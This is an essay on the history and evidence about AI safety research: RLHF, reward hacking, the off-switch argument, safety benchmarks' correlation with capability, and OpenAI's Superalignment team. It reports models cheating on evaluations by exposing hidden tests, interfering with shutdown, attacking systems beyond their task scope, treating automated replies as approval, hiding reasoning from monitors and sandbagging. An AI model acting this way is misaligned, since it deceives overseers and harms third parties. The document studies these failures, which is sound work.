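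When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally forever. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted. People had to keep comparing new clips as the agent's behaviour changed.

The method assumes little about future AI except that developers train it by rewarding behaviour and that people can recognise good behaviour, even if they can't demonstrate it. It doesn't depend on language, although Christiano did try it on the language models of 2017. That prototype wasn't promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then started a larger team at OpenAI, which got a first version working on language models in 2019.

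By then the models were improving quickly, but they weren't good at following instructions. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next piece of text on a web page, so somebody who asked it for a poem about frogs might get a list of other poems to write. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team dealt with this. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, the team trained the language model on about 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score its answers.

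The result was InstructGPT. Contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a text in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also wrote about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful answers, but it was no less biased. Contractors who hadn't supplied training data preferred it about as often as those who had. Ouyang and colleagues point out, though, that the model had learned the preferences of a small group of contractors and researchers, not human values in general.

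OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way, using a method that safety researchers had earlier tried out on Pong, and released it in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by the following January.

This is the clearest evidence in the history of AI against the timing claim. It is weaker evidence about severe harm, because RLHF relies on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad, and safety researchers worry most about systems whose work people can't judge. Nobody has shown that RLHF would control such a system.

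### Whether RLHF mainly sped up commercial AI

RLHF made AI much easier to sell, and some people who worry about AI think it did more harm than good for that reason. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, defended the work in early 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed with him at length in the comments.

Habryka thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion of capabilities research would have, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He also doubted that others were about to invent RLHF independently. Apart from OpenAI, the only lab he knew of with a working RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people had gone.

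Christiano replied that ChatGPT did well because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could use, and because the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had threatened and insulted users. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and that this had made it commercially useless, but he was relying on another forum user's guess.

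InstructGPT provides better evidence, because contractors preferred its answers 73% of the time to those of a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate answers contractors had written. This makes it harder to argue, as Christiano did, that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. It doesn't show how many people would have used ChatGPT without RLHF, because the contractors may have thought the answers they preferred were only slightly better.

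The two came closer on the size of the effect. Habryka said he was comparing his $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2% to 5%, and guessed that this could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought this money would speed up AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, which would make it between three and ten weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

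Christiano thought the benefits of RLHF justified its downsides. Researchers can't find out how RLHF fails until somebody has made it work, and without it they would still be dealing with simpler failures. More ambitious methods, such as having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, use many of the same parts. He also thought that holding RLHF back would leave people underestimating AI for longer, making progress more abrupt when they caught up. Critics objected that RLHF hides problems because it teaches a model to avoid what looks bad to people, and some bad behavior looks fine. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that models trained with it give them more realistic examples of systems that mislead their judges.

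Christiano also argued that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually. If so, the harm his team did by speeding up AI was smaller, but so was the good, because safety researchers would have had the same method a little later. He accepted that both the harm and the good came from making things happen sooner.

Neither of them thought the work had been too early to matter. The case fits less well with the claim that safety should not be a separate job. A product team would have wanted RLHF too, which suggests that safety was part of making AI useful, but the people who developed it and made it work for GPT-3 were mostly safety researchers.

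### The cleaning robot

A year before the RLHF paper, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five problems for researchers to work on. They thought that talk of superintelligence often became too speculative to be useful, and preferred to start from the machine learning of the time. They illustrated each problem with a robot that cleans an office:

- *Negative side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
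- *Reward hacking.* The robot gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- *Scalable oversight.* The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask somebody about every object.
- *Safe exploration.* The robot should try different ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift.* The robot learned to clean in an office, and some of its habits are dangerous in a factory.

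*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) predicted that the problems it listed would matter more as AI systems learned more by trial and error, worked in more complicated surroundings and acted with less supervision. All three changes have happened. Other researchers soon turned some of the problems into experiments. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) has small computer games in which an agent can get a high score by doing the wrong thing. Standard learning programs did this, as the designers expected, because nothing in the programs prevented it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the 2016 paper's list of problems and its example of a cleaning robot, although this only shows that people find them a convenient way to explain the subject.

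For scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the reward from a small number of human judgments, and testing the approach on Atari games. Two of them, Amodei and Christiano, did roughly this the following year.

Reward hacking is the best test of the foresight in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper argued that reward hacking has general causes and isn't simply the result of careless design. For example, a manager might notice that a cleaning robot uses more bleach on days when it cleans more, and reward it for using bleach. The robot can then get the same reward by pouring bleach down the drain. The paper also argued that complicated systems have more places for something to go wrong. Suppose each part of a system has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that the agent could exploit. With 10 parts, the chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or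 about 10%. With 300 parts, it is 95%. The paper therefore said reward hacking would probably become more common "as agents and environments increase in complexity".

In June 2026 METR (2026) had trouble measuring an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it cheated so often. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the hours it would take a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depends on what happens to those attempts:

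| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. By the lowest estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR's task wording may also have caused some of the cheating. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR denies that this changed its conclusions.

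So the 2016 prediction was right, and the definition of the problem still fits. The remedies have done less well. Amodei and colleagues listed ten but doubted that they would solve the problem completely. One was to train the reward model in advance and then leave it alone, which is roughly what led to the endless rallies in Pong. Another was the *trip wire*, a weakness that developers deliberately leave in a system to see whether the agent exploits it. Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable agent might recognise the trap and avoid it while misbehaving elsewhere. METR has a similar worry about newer models. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, and would be more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it.

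### The off-switch

Some theorists made predictions about agents in general, without any particular kind of machine learning in mind. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves. MIRI, the institute where Soares worked, gives the same argument in *The Problem*, its 2025 introduction to AI risk. Like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, an AI system needs only a goal and the ability to plan, not an instinct for self-preservation, to protect itself.

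The argument works best for long tasks. Suppose a robot sorts parcels for N days, and that each night there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off for good. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to work for

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... + 0.99^(N − 1) = (1 − 0.99^N) / 0.01 days.

If the robot spends the first of N days disabling the switch, it works for N − 1 days. Over ten days that gives 9 days of work, compared with 9.6 if it leaves the switch alone, so a robot that cares only about parcels leaves it alone. Over 100 days, disabling the switch gives 99 days of work instead of 63. Disabling it gives more work once the period reaches 15 days. The same would be true of a robot that painted fences or proved theorems.

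The argument that a robot would disable its off switch assumes that the robot plans over its whole period of operation, understands what the switch does and has no goal except its output. Russell's alternative, a robot that is unsure what people want, has a reason to leave the switch alone. The theorists couldn't show that developers would build the first kind of robot rather than the second.

In later experiments, some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down, though how often depended heavily on the model and its instructions. Theorists had predicted this, reasoning that a system would resist shutdown because it couldn't finish its task once switched off. But the models may instead have been imitating the many stories in their training text about robots that refuse to be switched off, and that would need a different remedy. The theory was most useful in giving people something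 specific to test for.

### MIRI's mathematics

MIRI did more early theory than almost anyone. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent machine would be more moral. Yudkowsky changed his mind, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on alignment, according to its 2024 strategy update. From 2013 its main research programme was Agent Foundations, the study of what it means for an agent to reason and act well when it can't compute everything and is part of the world it is trying to understand.

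The programme did produce mathematics. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI published logical induction, a method for putting probabilities on mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with a reasonably fast program can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. This was real progress on the problem whose solution Soares hoped would be the calculus of AI, but the method is far too slow to use. By 2020 researchers at MIRI were working on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities you have considered. Garrabrant had also developed *Cartesian frames*, which describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. None of this work has visibly affected how companies train or test language models.

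In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a different and mostly secret programme. Nobody fully understands neural networks, which developers train by adjusting millions or billions of numbers a little at a time to reduce errors. Soares and Yudkowsky wanted new foundations for AI that people could understand and align more easily. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", because neither of them had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. This was partly because they thought AGI might arrive before the project produced anything. He didn't know whether to blame the way they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind it.

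Soares was writing about the programme that began in 2017, though people sometimes apply his verdict to all of MIRI's mathematics. Agent Foundations continued on a smaller scale. One employee, giving a personal opinion in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called it "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agents. The employee thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Outsiders can't check much of this, since MIRI never published most of the work.

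MIRI's leaders later became gloomier about the field, writing in their strategy update that it had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI". By December 2024 MIRI (2024) had concluded that the field had progressed "far too slow[ly] to prevent disaster", and it now puts most of its effort into persuading governments and the public to stop the development of more powerful AI. One reader of the strategy update thought this was premature, because perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions.

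MIRI judged its work by whether it would prevent superintelligent AI from killing everyone, and RLHF would fail by that standard too. If the standard is use in real AI systems, RLHF easily meets it and MIRI's mathematics doesn't.

### Why some of the work carried over

RLHF and MIRI's mathematics both began before capable systems existed, so an early start can't explain why only RLHF spread. One difference is that Christiano's team could try their method on the systems of 2017 and see it go wrong, which nobody could do by running logical induction on a real problem. Amodei thought in 2017 that safety work should also be useful immediately, which would have favoured research like RLHF. His interviewer in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* recalled having doubted in 2015 that mathematical safety work would be productive. That doubt deserves some credit because it came before anyone knew how the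 work would turn out.

RLHF also relied on far fewer assumptions about future AI than MIRI's 2017 programme did. It works with almost any program that can learn from a score, whether that program plays Pong or writes letters. In the earlier example of dividing 100 units of labour, it was early work with a high *r*. MIRI's programme depended on developers adopting a new kind of AI, but they kept improving the existing kind.

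Companies would also pay people to get RLHF working because they wanted models that follow instructions, but they had no commercial reason to fund work on Cartesian frames. RLHF's history is therefore a poor guide to what happens to research on failures that don't hurt sales, such as a capable system that behaves well only while it suits its purposes. Even good early work on such failures might have gone unused.

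The researchers' experience mattered as well as the 2017 paper. Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote both that paper and the InstructGPT paper, and OpenAI's safety researchers spent much of the time between the two making the method work on language. This is close to what Ord meant by self-improvement. If the researchers had started in 2022, they would have had better models to work with but much less practice.

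### The trouble with hindsight

People remember the early ideas that worked. *Concrete Problems* contains dozens of suggestions, few of which are mentioned now. One was to penalise an agent for changing its surroundings. In the simplest version, a robot is penalised for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, which gives it a reason to stop anyone else from moving a chair. It is even less clear what such a penalty would measure for a chatbot that advises somebody to resign. MIRI is unusual in having announced a failure, so the record probably makes the field look more successful than it was, as with other technologies.

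Vague predictions also seem more accurate in hindsight. Amodei and colleagues didn't say when reward hacking would become common or how often it would happen. If it had still been rare in 2026, someone could have said that agents weren't complicated enough yet. Predictions that AI systems would resist being switched off were similarly vague. A prediction that half of all models would resist shutdown by 2025 would have been more impressive if it came true, because it could more easily have been wrong.

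It is even harder to know what would have happened without the early work. Christiano and colleagues cite research on learning from human ratings that goes back to at least 2009, and describe their 2017 contribution as scaling it up to deep neural networks. Researchers with no interest in safety could have done that too. The early start gained two years at most if they would have done it by 2019, and perhaps five if nobody would have tried until companies had chatbots to sell.

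2026 may be too early to judge the failures. Cryptographers had been studying lattices for about 20 years before NIST began looking for new encryption methods. Some of MIRI's mathematics may also become useful later, though MIRI's own leaders don't expect there to be enough time for that.

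## Measurements of whether safety improves as models improve

The strong form of the integration claim is that a system which works well will turn out safe. If that is true, more capable models should do better on safety tests, even if nobody has worked specifically on their safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of models to see how far this was true. The title is their word for presenting an improvement in capabilities as an improvement in safety.

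### One score for capability

They used 26 chat models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, and 27 base models, which had mostly just learned to predict text. Each model took 12 tests of general ability, on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. The team then turned the 12 results into one capability score:

1. They rescaled each test so that the models' average was 0 and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.
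2. They looked for the weighted sum of the 12 results that varied most from model to model, using weights whose squares add up to 1. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
3. They took each model's weighted sum as its capability score.

If the weights were all equal, each would be 1/√12, about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score 12 × 0.29, about 3.5. Mixtral 8x22B, a strong model at the time, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. The score alone accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

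The team then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They used Spearman's correlation, which (when there are no ties) is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. Four of the differences are 1 and the other is 0, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite rankings give −100%.

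For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. The average correlation between their own capability tests was 67.5%. They call anything below 40% low, which is a sensible cut-off for this number of models. With 26 unrelated models, chance would produce a correlation above 39% or below -39% about one time in 20. Some of the models were closely related, so the real uncertainty is larger.

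### What rose with capability and what fell

These are the main results for chat models. The team reversed scores where necessary, so that a higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday right and wrong | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Copes with questions picked to fool older models | 81.5% |
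| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| AdvGLUE | Copes with typos and distracting sentences | 65.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Copes with stronger attacks of the same kind | 45.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
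| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Doesn't fill gaps in the facts with stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (three subjects) | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

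Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are closely tied to general capabilities. Scores on most of those also rose with the amount of computing power used in training, so a company could improve them just by training a bigger model. For this half, the strong form looks roughly right. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should work on something else, since the builders will improve these scores anyway.

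Some of the highest correlations are less surprising than they look. GPQA and QuALITY are exams that safety researchers use to study how people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Those experiments test whether the supervisor ends up with the right answer. A model's own score on the exam is not a good measure of its safety. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure whether people like a model's answers. The system Christiano worries about, which is helpful only while that suits its purposes, could do very well on both.

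On the ethics benchmarks, more capable models were better at recognising what people consider wrong, but they behaved somewhat worse in the adventure games and were much more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. This resembles Christiano's distinction between failing to understand what people want and not trying to provide it. But three benchmarks are weak evidence for a general rule, and Ren and colleagues warn against trusting such distinctions without measurements to support them.

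They have good reason for the warning. A common argument is that developers needn't work on resistance to attack because a very intelligent system wouldn't fall for silly tricks. The evidence supports this well for ANLI's misleading questions but poorly for jailbreaks. Image recognition shows the same split, and few people would have predicted both results. Accuracy on naturally confusing photographs had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to tiny deliberate changes in the pixels had a −41.8% correlation with it.

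WMDP's design makes its large negative figures almost inevitable. It asks about biology, chemistry and computer security and counts wrong answers as safer, so a model that knows more science will usually do worse. But the danger is real, because some of the knowledge that helps a chemistry student would also help a poisoner.

### Two ways to score a forecast

Whether a test seems to measure safety can depend on how researchers score it. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure, which helps people know when to rely on it. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. It had a correlation of 95.5% with chat models' accuracy on a general-knowledge test, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

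A Brier score can improve because a forecaster knows more, even if calibration stays the same. In a town where it rains on half of all days, one forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every morning. Another gives 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days, respectively. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the second has a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 because the second knows more about the weather. A company that reported only the Brier score could present greater knowledge as greater honesty about uncertainty.

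The chat models also had calibration errors about 11.5% higher on average than the base models. Chat training had apparently made the models' confidence a less reliable guide to whether their answers were correct.

### Safety work that a correlation can hide

A high correlation doesn't prove that capability produces safety. The companies that train the strongest models may also do the most safety work, so scores on a safety benchmark could rise with capability even if capability contributed nothing.

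The base models provide a partial check, since they have had little safety training. Among them, TruthfulQA had a correlation of 69.7% with capability, compared with 81.2% among chat models. For MT-Bench the figures were 64.2% and 78.7%. The correlation for sycophancy hardly changed, at −65.6%. Safety training may account for some of the difference between base and chat models, but most of the correlation was there without it. The objection is reasonable in general but fairly weak for these benchmarks.

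A correlation can also fail to reflect successful safety work. If every developer doubled its model's resistance to jailbreaks, the ranking of the models would stay the same, and so would the correlation. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of any improvement. Five models that scored between 50.1% and 50.5% on a test would have a correlation of 100% if they ranked in the same order by capability.

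These results are from 2024, and the models tested are now several generations old. Ren and colleagues expected such results to change. They thought ANLI might have measured something distinct from general ability when models were weaker, and they asked designers of new safety benchmarks to publish each benchmark's correlation with capability.

### Beating the trend

If safety improves partly because capabilities improve, safety researchers should get credit only for the rest of the improvement. Christiano used this idea, differential progress, in his argument, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had applied it to technology in general in 2002. Hendrycks and Mazeika turned it into a test for individual pieces of research in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). A method passes if it improves safety by more than safety would have improved by default. Researchers therefore have to measure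 and report its effects on both a safety score and general capabilities.

They apply the test to anomaly detection, noticing when an input is unlike anything the system learned from. For example, a hospital might want a program that reads X-rays to alert a doctor when it is given a scan of a dog. Detectors get better as image classifiers get more accurate, so a better detector is not an achievement by itself. Suppose that among ordinary classifiers, each extra point of accuracy comes with half a point of detection. A new method that adds 4 points of accuracy and 2 of detection has gained 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 points beyond the trend. If it instead adds 3 points of detection and no accuracy, it has gained 3 points beyond the trend.

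Those numbers are invented, but Hendrycks and Mazeika plot real classifiers in this way and find that some detection methods beat the trend and so pass the test. A method that only made the classifier more accurate failed because it moved along the trend line.

They are also doubtful about training language models on people's preferences for tasks such as summarising and writing code, as OpenAI did when it used RLHF on GPT-3. They argue that users prefer more capable models, so this training can amount to making models more capable. They object for a similar reason to "truthfulness" that comes from getting more facts right, and would rather researchers worked on honesty and calibration.

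Whether RLHF fails the test depends on what counts as a capability. RLHF reduced made-up answers and made GPT-3 far more useful, without adding much to what the model knew. It could therefore pass if capability is measured by knowledge, but it would fail if capability is measured by what customers can do with the model. The test is also applied to one method at a time, whereas Christiano defended RLHF partly as a step towards methods that need it.

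Some researchers object that they have to advance capabilities to study the safety problems of more capable systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can let others advance capabilities and use the results later. Others have continued to advance capabilities since 2022. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't want safety and capabilities researchers to be opponents, and they compare safety researchers to security engineers, who work alongside the people writing the rest of the software. On this view, the specialists' job is to improve the aspects of safety that ordinary development would neglect.

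### GPT-6 Astra and the models around it

More recent evidence comes from companies and governments that test each new model against the last. On 28 September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison of three OpenAI models in simulated security tests, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to specify exactly what was in scope.

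These figures reflect both willingness and skill, because a model has to attempt an attack and succeed at it. If both newer models had tried in 30% of runs, and Sol had succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, the results would have been 6.3% and 29.1%, almost exactly what AISI found. Astra is certainly more skilful than Sol. In another AISI test, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Astra broke into a simulated company network with strong defences in every completed run, while Sol did so in none. But AISI found that Astra did several kinds of forbidden things more often than the older models, so skill is probably only part of the explanation.

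Astra behaved better in one respect. It often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, show safety improving. It built one of them after its agents broke out of a security test in July and into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what it is allowed to access. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was better at resisting jailbreaks and instructions hidden in web pages, and that it received about half as many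 flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks.

OpenAI and AISI seem to have measured the same thing and got opposite results. Their tests differed in many details, including the automated reply, and training that stops a model from straying in one situation may not stop it in a slightly different one. OpenAI also had an interest in a good result, though it published bad ones too. Neither test alone is enough to conclude that Astra is safer or more dangerous than Sol in general.

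Even where Astra did better, the gains don't support the strong form of the integration claim, because OpenAI attributes them to deliberate work, including new training against jailbreaks and changes to the data and grading used in training. The gains fit the weak form quite well, since OpenAI made these improvements while building the model.

The next release was closer to an example of capability rising without safety work keeping up. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work and by 9 percentage points on a test of scientific work. But according to OpenAI's safety documentation, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about the same on most alignment tests and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI also found that the model had become easier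 to jailbreak, and had to adjust when it refuses requests. Mowshowitz thinks even equal scores mean OpenAI is falling behind, because the tests become more misleading and the challenge grows as models improve.

Usefulness and safety can also conflict directly. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes how developers had made the model, which OpenAI shelved, less likely to give up on hard tasks, but had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

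### Models that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Models increasingly notice when they are being tested, and OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what it can conclude from its alignment results. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing than GPT-6 Astra. AISI considers this the main limitation of its own comparison, since Astra may have acted differently after noticing that its surroundings were simulated. It could have behaved better because it suspected a test, or worse because it thought nobody could get hurt.

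Developers also rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This worked less well for Astra than for Sol. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without getting caught. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from experiments in which researchers told the model to hide.

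This makes the drop in flags harder to interpret. If Sol and Astra each misbehaved 100 times, and the monitors caught 80 of Sol's actions and 40 of Astra's, the flags would halve even though Astra misbehaved just as often. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra does misbehave less, but the flag counts leave out any misbehavior the monitors miss.

Testing one model at a time also misses failures that arise when agents work together. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can do something forbidden together even if neither can do it alone. For example, if one can read the payroll and the other can send email, together they can email payroll data.

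Benchmarks also cover only the failures somebody thought to look for. In July 2026, models that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations during what it considered a routine security evaluation. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions all came from a few connected behaviours, so the counts don't show that Mythos is eight times as dangerous as Sol. AISI says information from earlier incidents is valuable for assessing new models. This information can't reveal a failure that no earlier model has shown, and AISI calls finding such failures "an urgent and open technical question".

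## What happened at companies that separated or merged safety work

Someone has to look for the failures that no benchmark covers yet, and AI companies have assigned this work in different ways. OpenAI set up separate safety teams and later disbanded most of them. Meta and xAI left more of the work to the people who build the products. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence made safety the stated purpose of the whole company. The record doesn't clearly favour any of these arrangements, partly because a separate team can still lack computing power or any say over a release.

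### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI started a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said the team was needed because RLHF wouldn't work on a system too advanced for people to judge. OpenAI thought such a system could arrive within the decade and admitted it had no way to control one. Other staff would keep working on the safety of ChatGPT.

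The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then use a great deal of computing power to scale up its work. To trust that AI, the team needed AI systems that help people judge the work of other AI systems, and automatic searches for bad behaviour and its causes inside the model. As a final check, the team would deliberately train some models to misbehave and see whether its methods caught them. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, gave mid-2027 as the deadline in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

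OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It never told the team what that meant, according to a source quoted by Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It could have been 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, which it expected many teams to work on, so it could have counted computing power used by other teams.

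Even on a generous reading of the promise, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk as OpenAI grew. If the company started with 100 units and tripled its total each year, a team that got 20 units every year would have 20% of the total in the first year, then 6.7%, 2.2% and 0.7%.

But half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%, however that figure was interpreted. OpenAI allocated its computing power every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between allocations. Leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as people would have to supervise a superintelligence, but one source said the shortage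 of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. One said the team had been short of computing power from the start, but most said things got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman came back, and Sutskever never returned to work. He had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its computing power. If most of the sources were right, the team suffered less from being separate than from depending on Sutskever alone for influence.

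Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time". He wanted his team to have influence as well as chips. *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* (Palazzolo) describes the team as a check on the researchers developing the AI, and reports Leike's complaint that it had too little say over the company's work.

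OpenAI then closed the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. The company said it would integrate the work more deeply with its research teams (Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024)). It had begun moving people weeks earlier, according to Gulf News' *Dismantling comes as such technology faces increased scrutiny from regulators*, so the two resignations can't fully explain the closure. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities". They put more weight on testing the models they were developing than on theories about how to make later ones safe. Their position is a mild version of both the integration claim and the timing claim.

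Later that month the board set up a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards, as Fortune (2024) reported. Altman was a member at first. In September OpenAI made the committee independent of management and said the committee could delay a release, a power Leike's team had never had.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that the number of people there working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This was his own count, based on his own judgment of whom to include. Many of these people had left the company altogether, whereas successful integration would have reduced the number of safety job titles by moving people to other teams to do the same work. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, went to Anthropic, so some of the research continued at a competitor.

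### OpenAI's later teams

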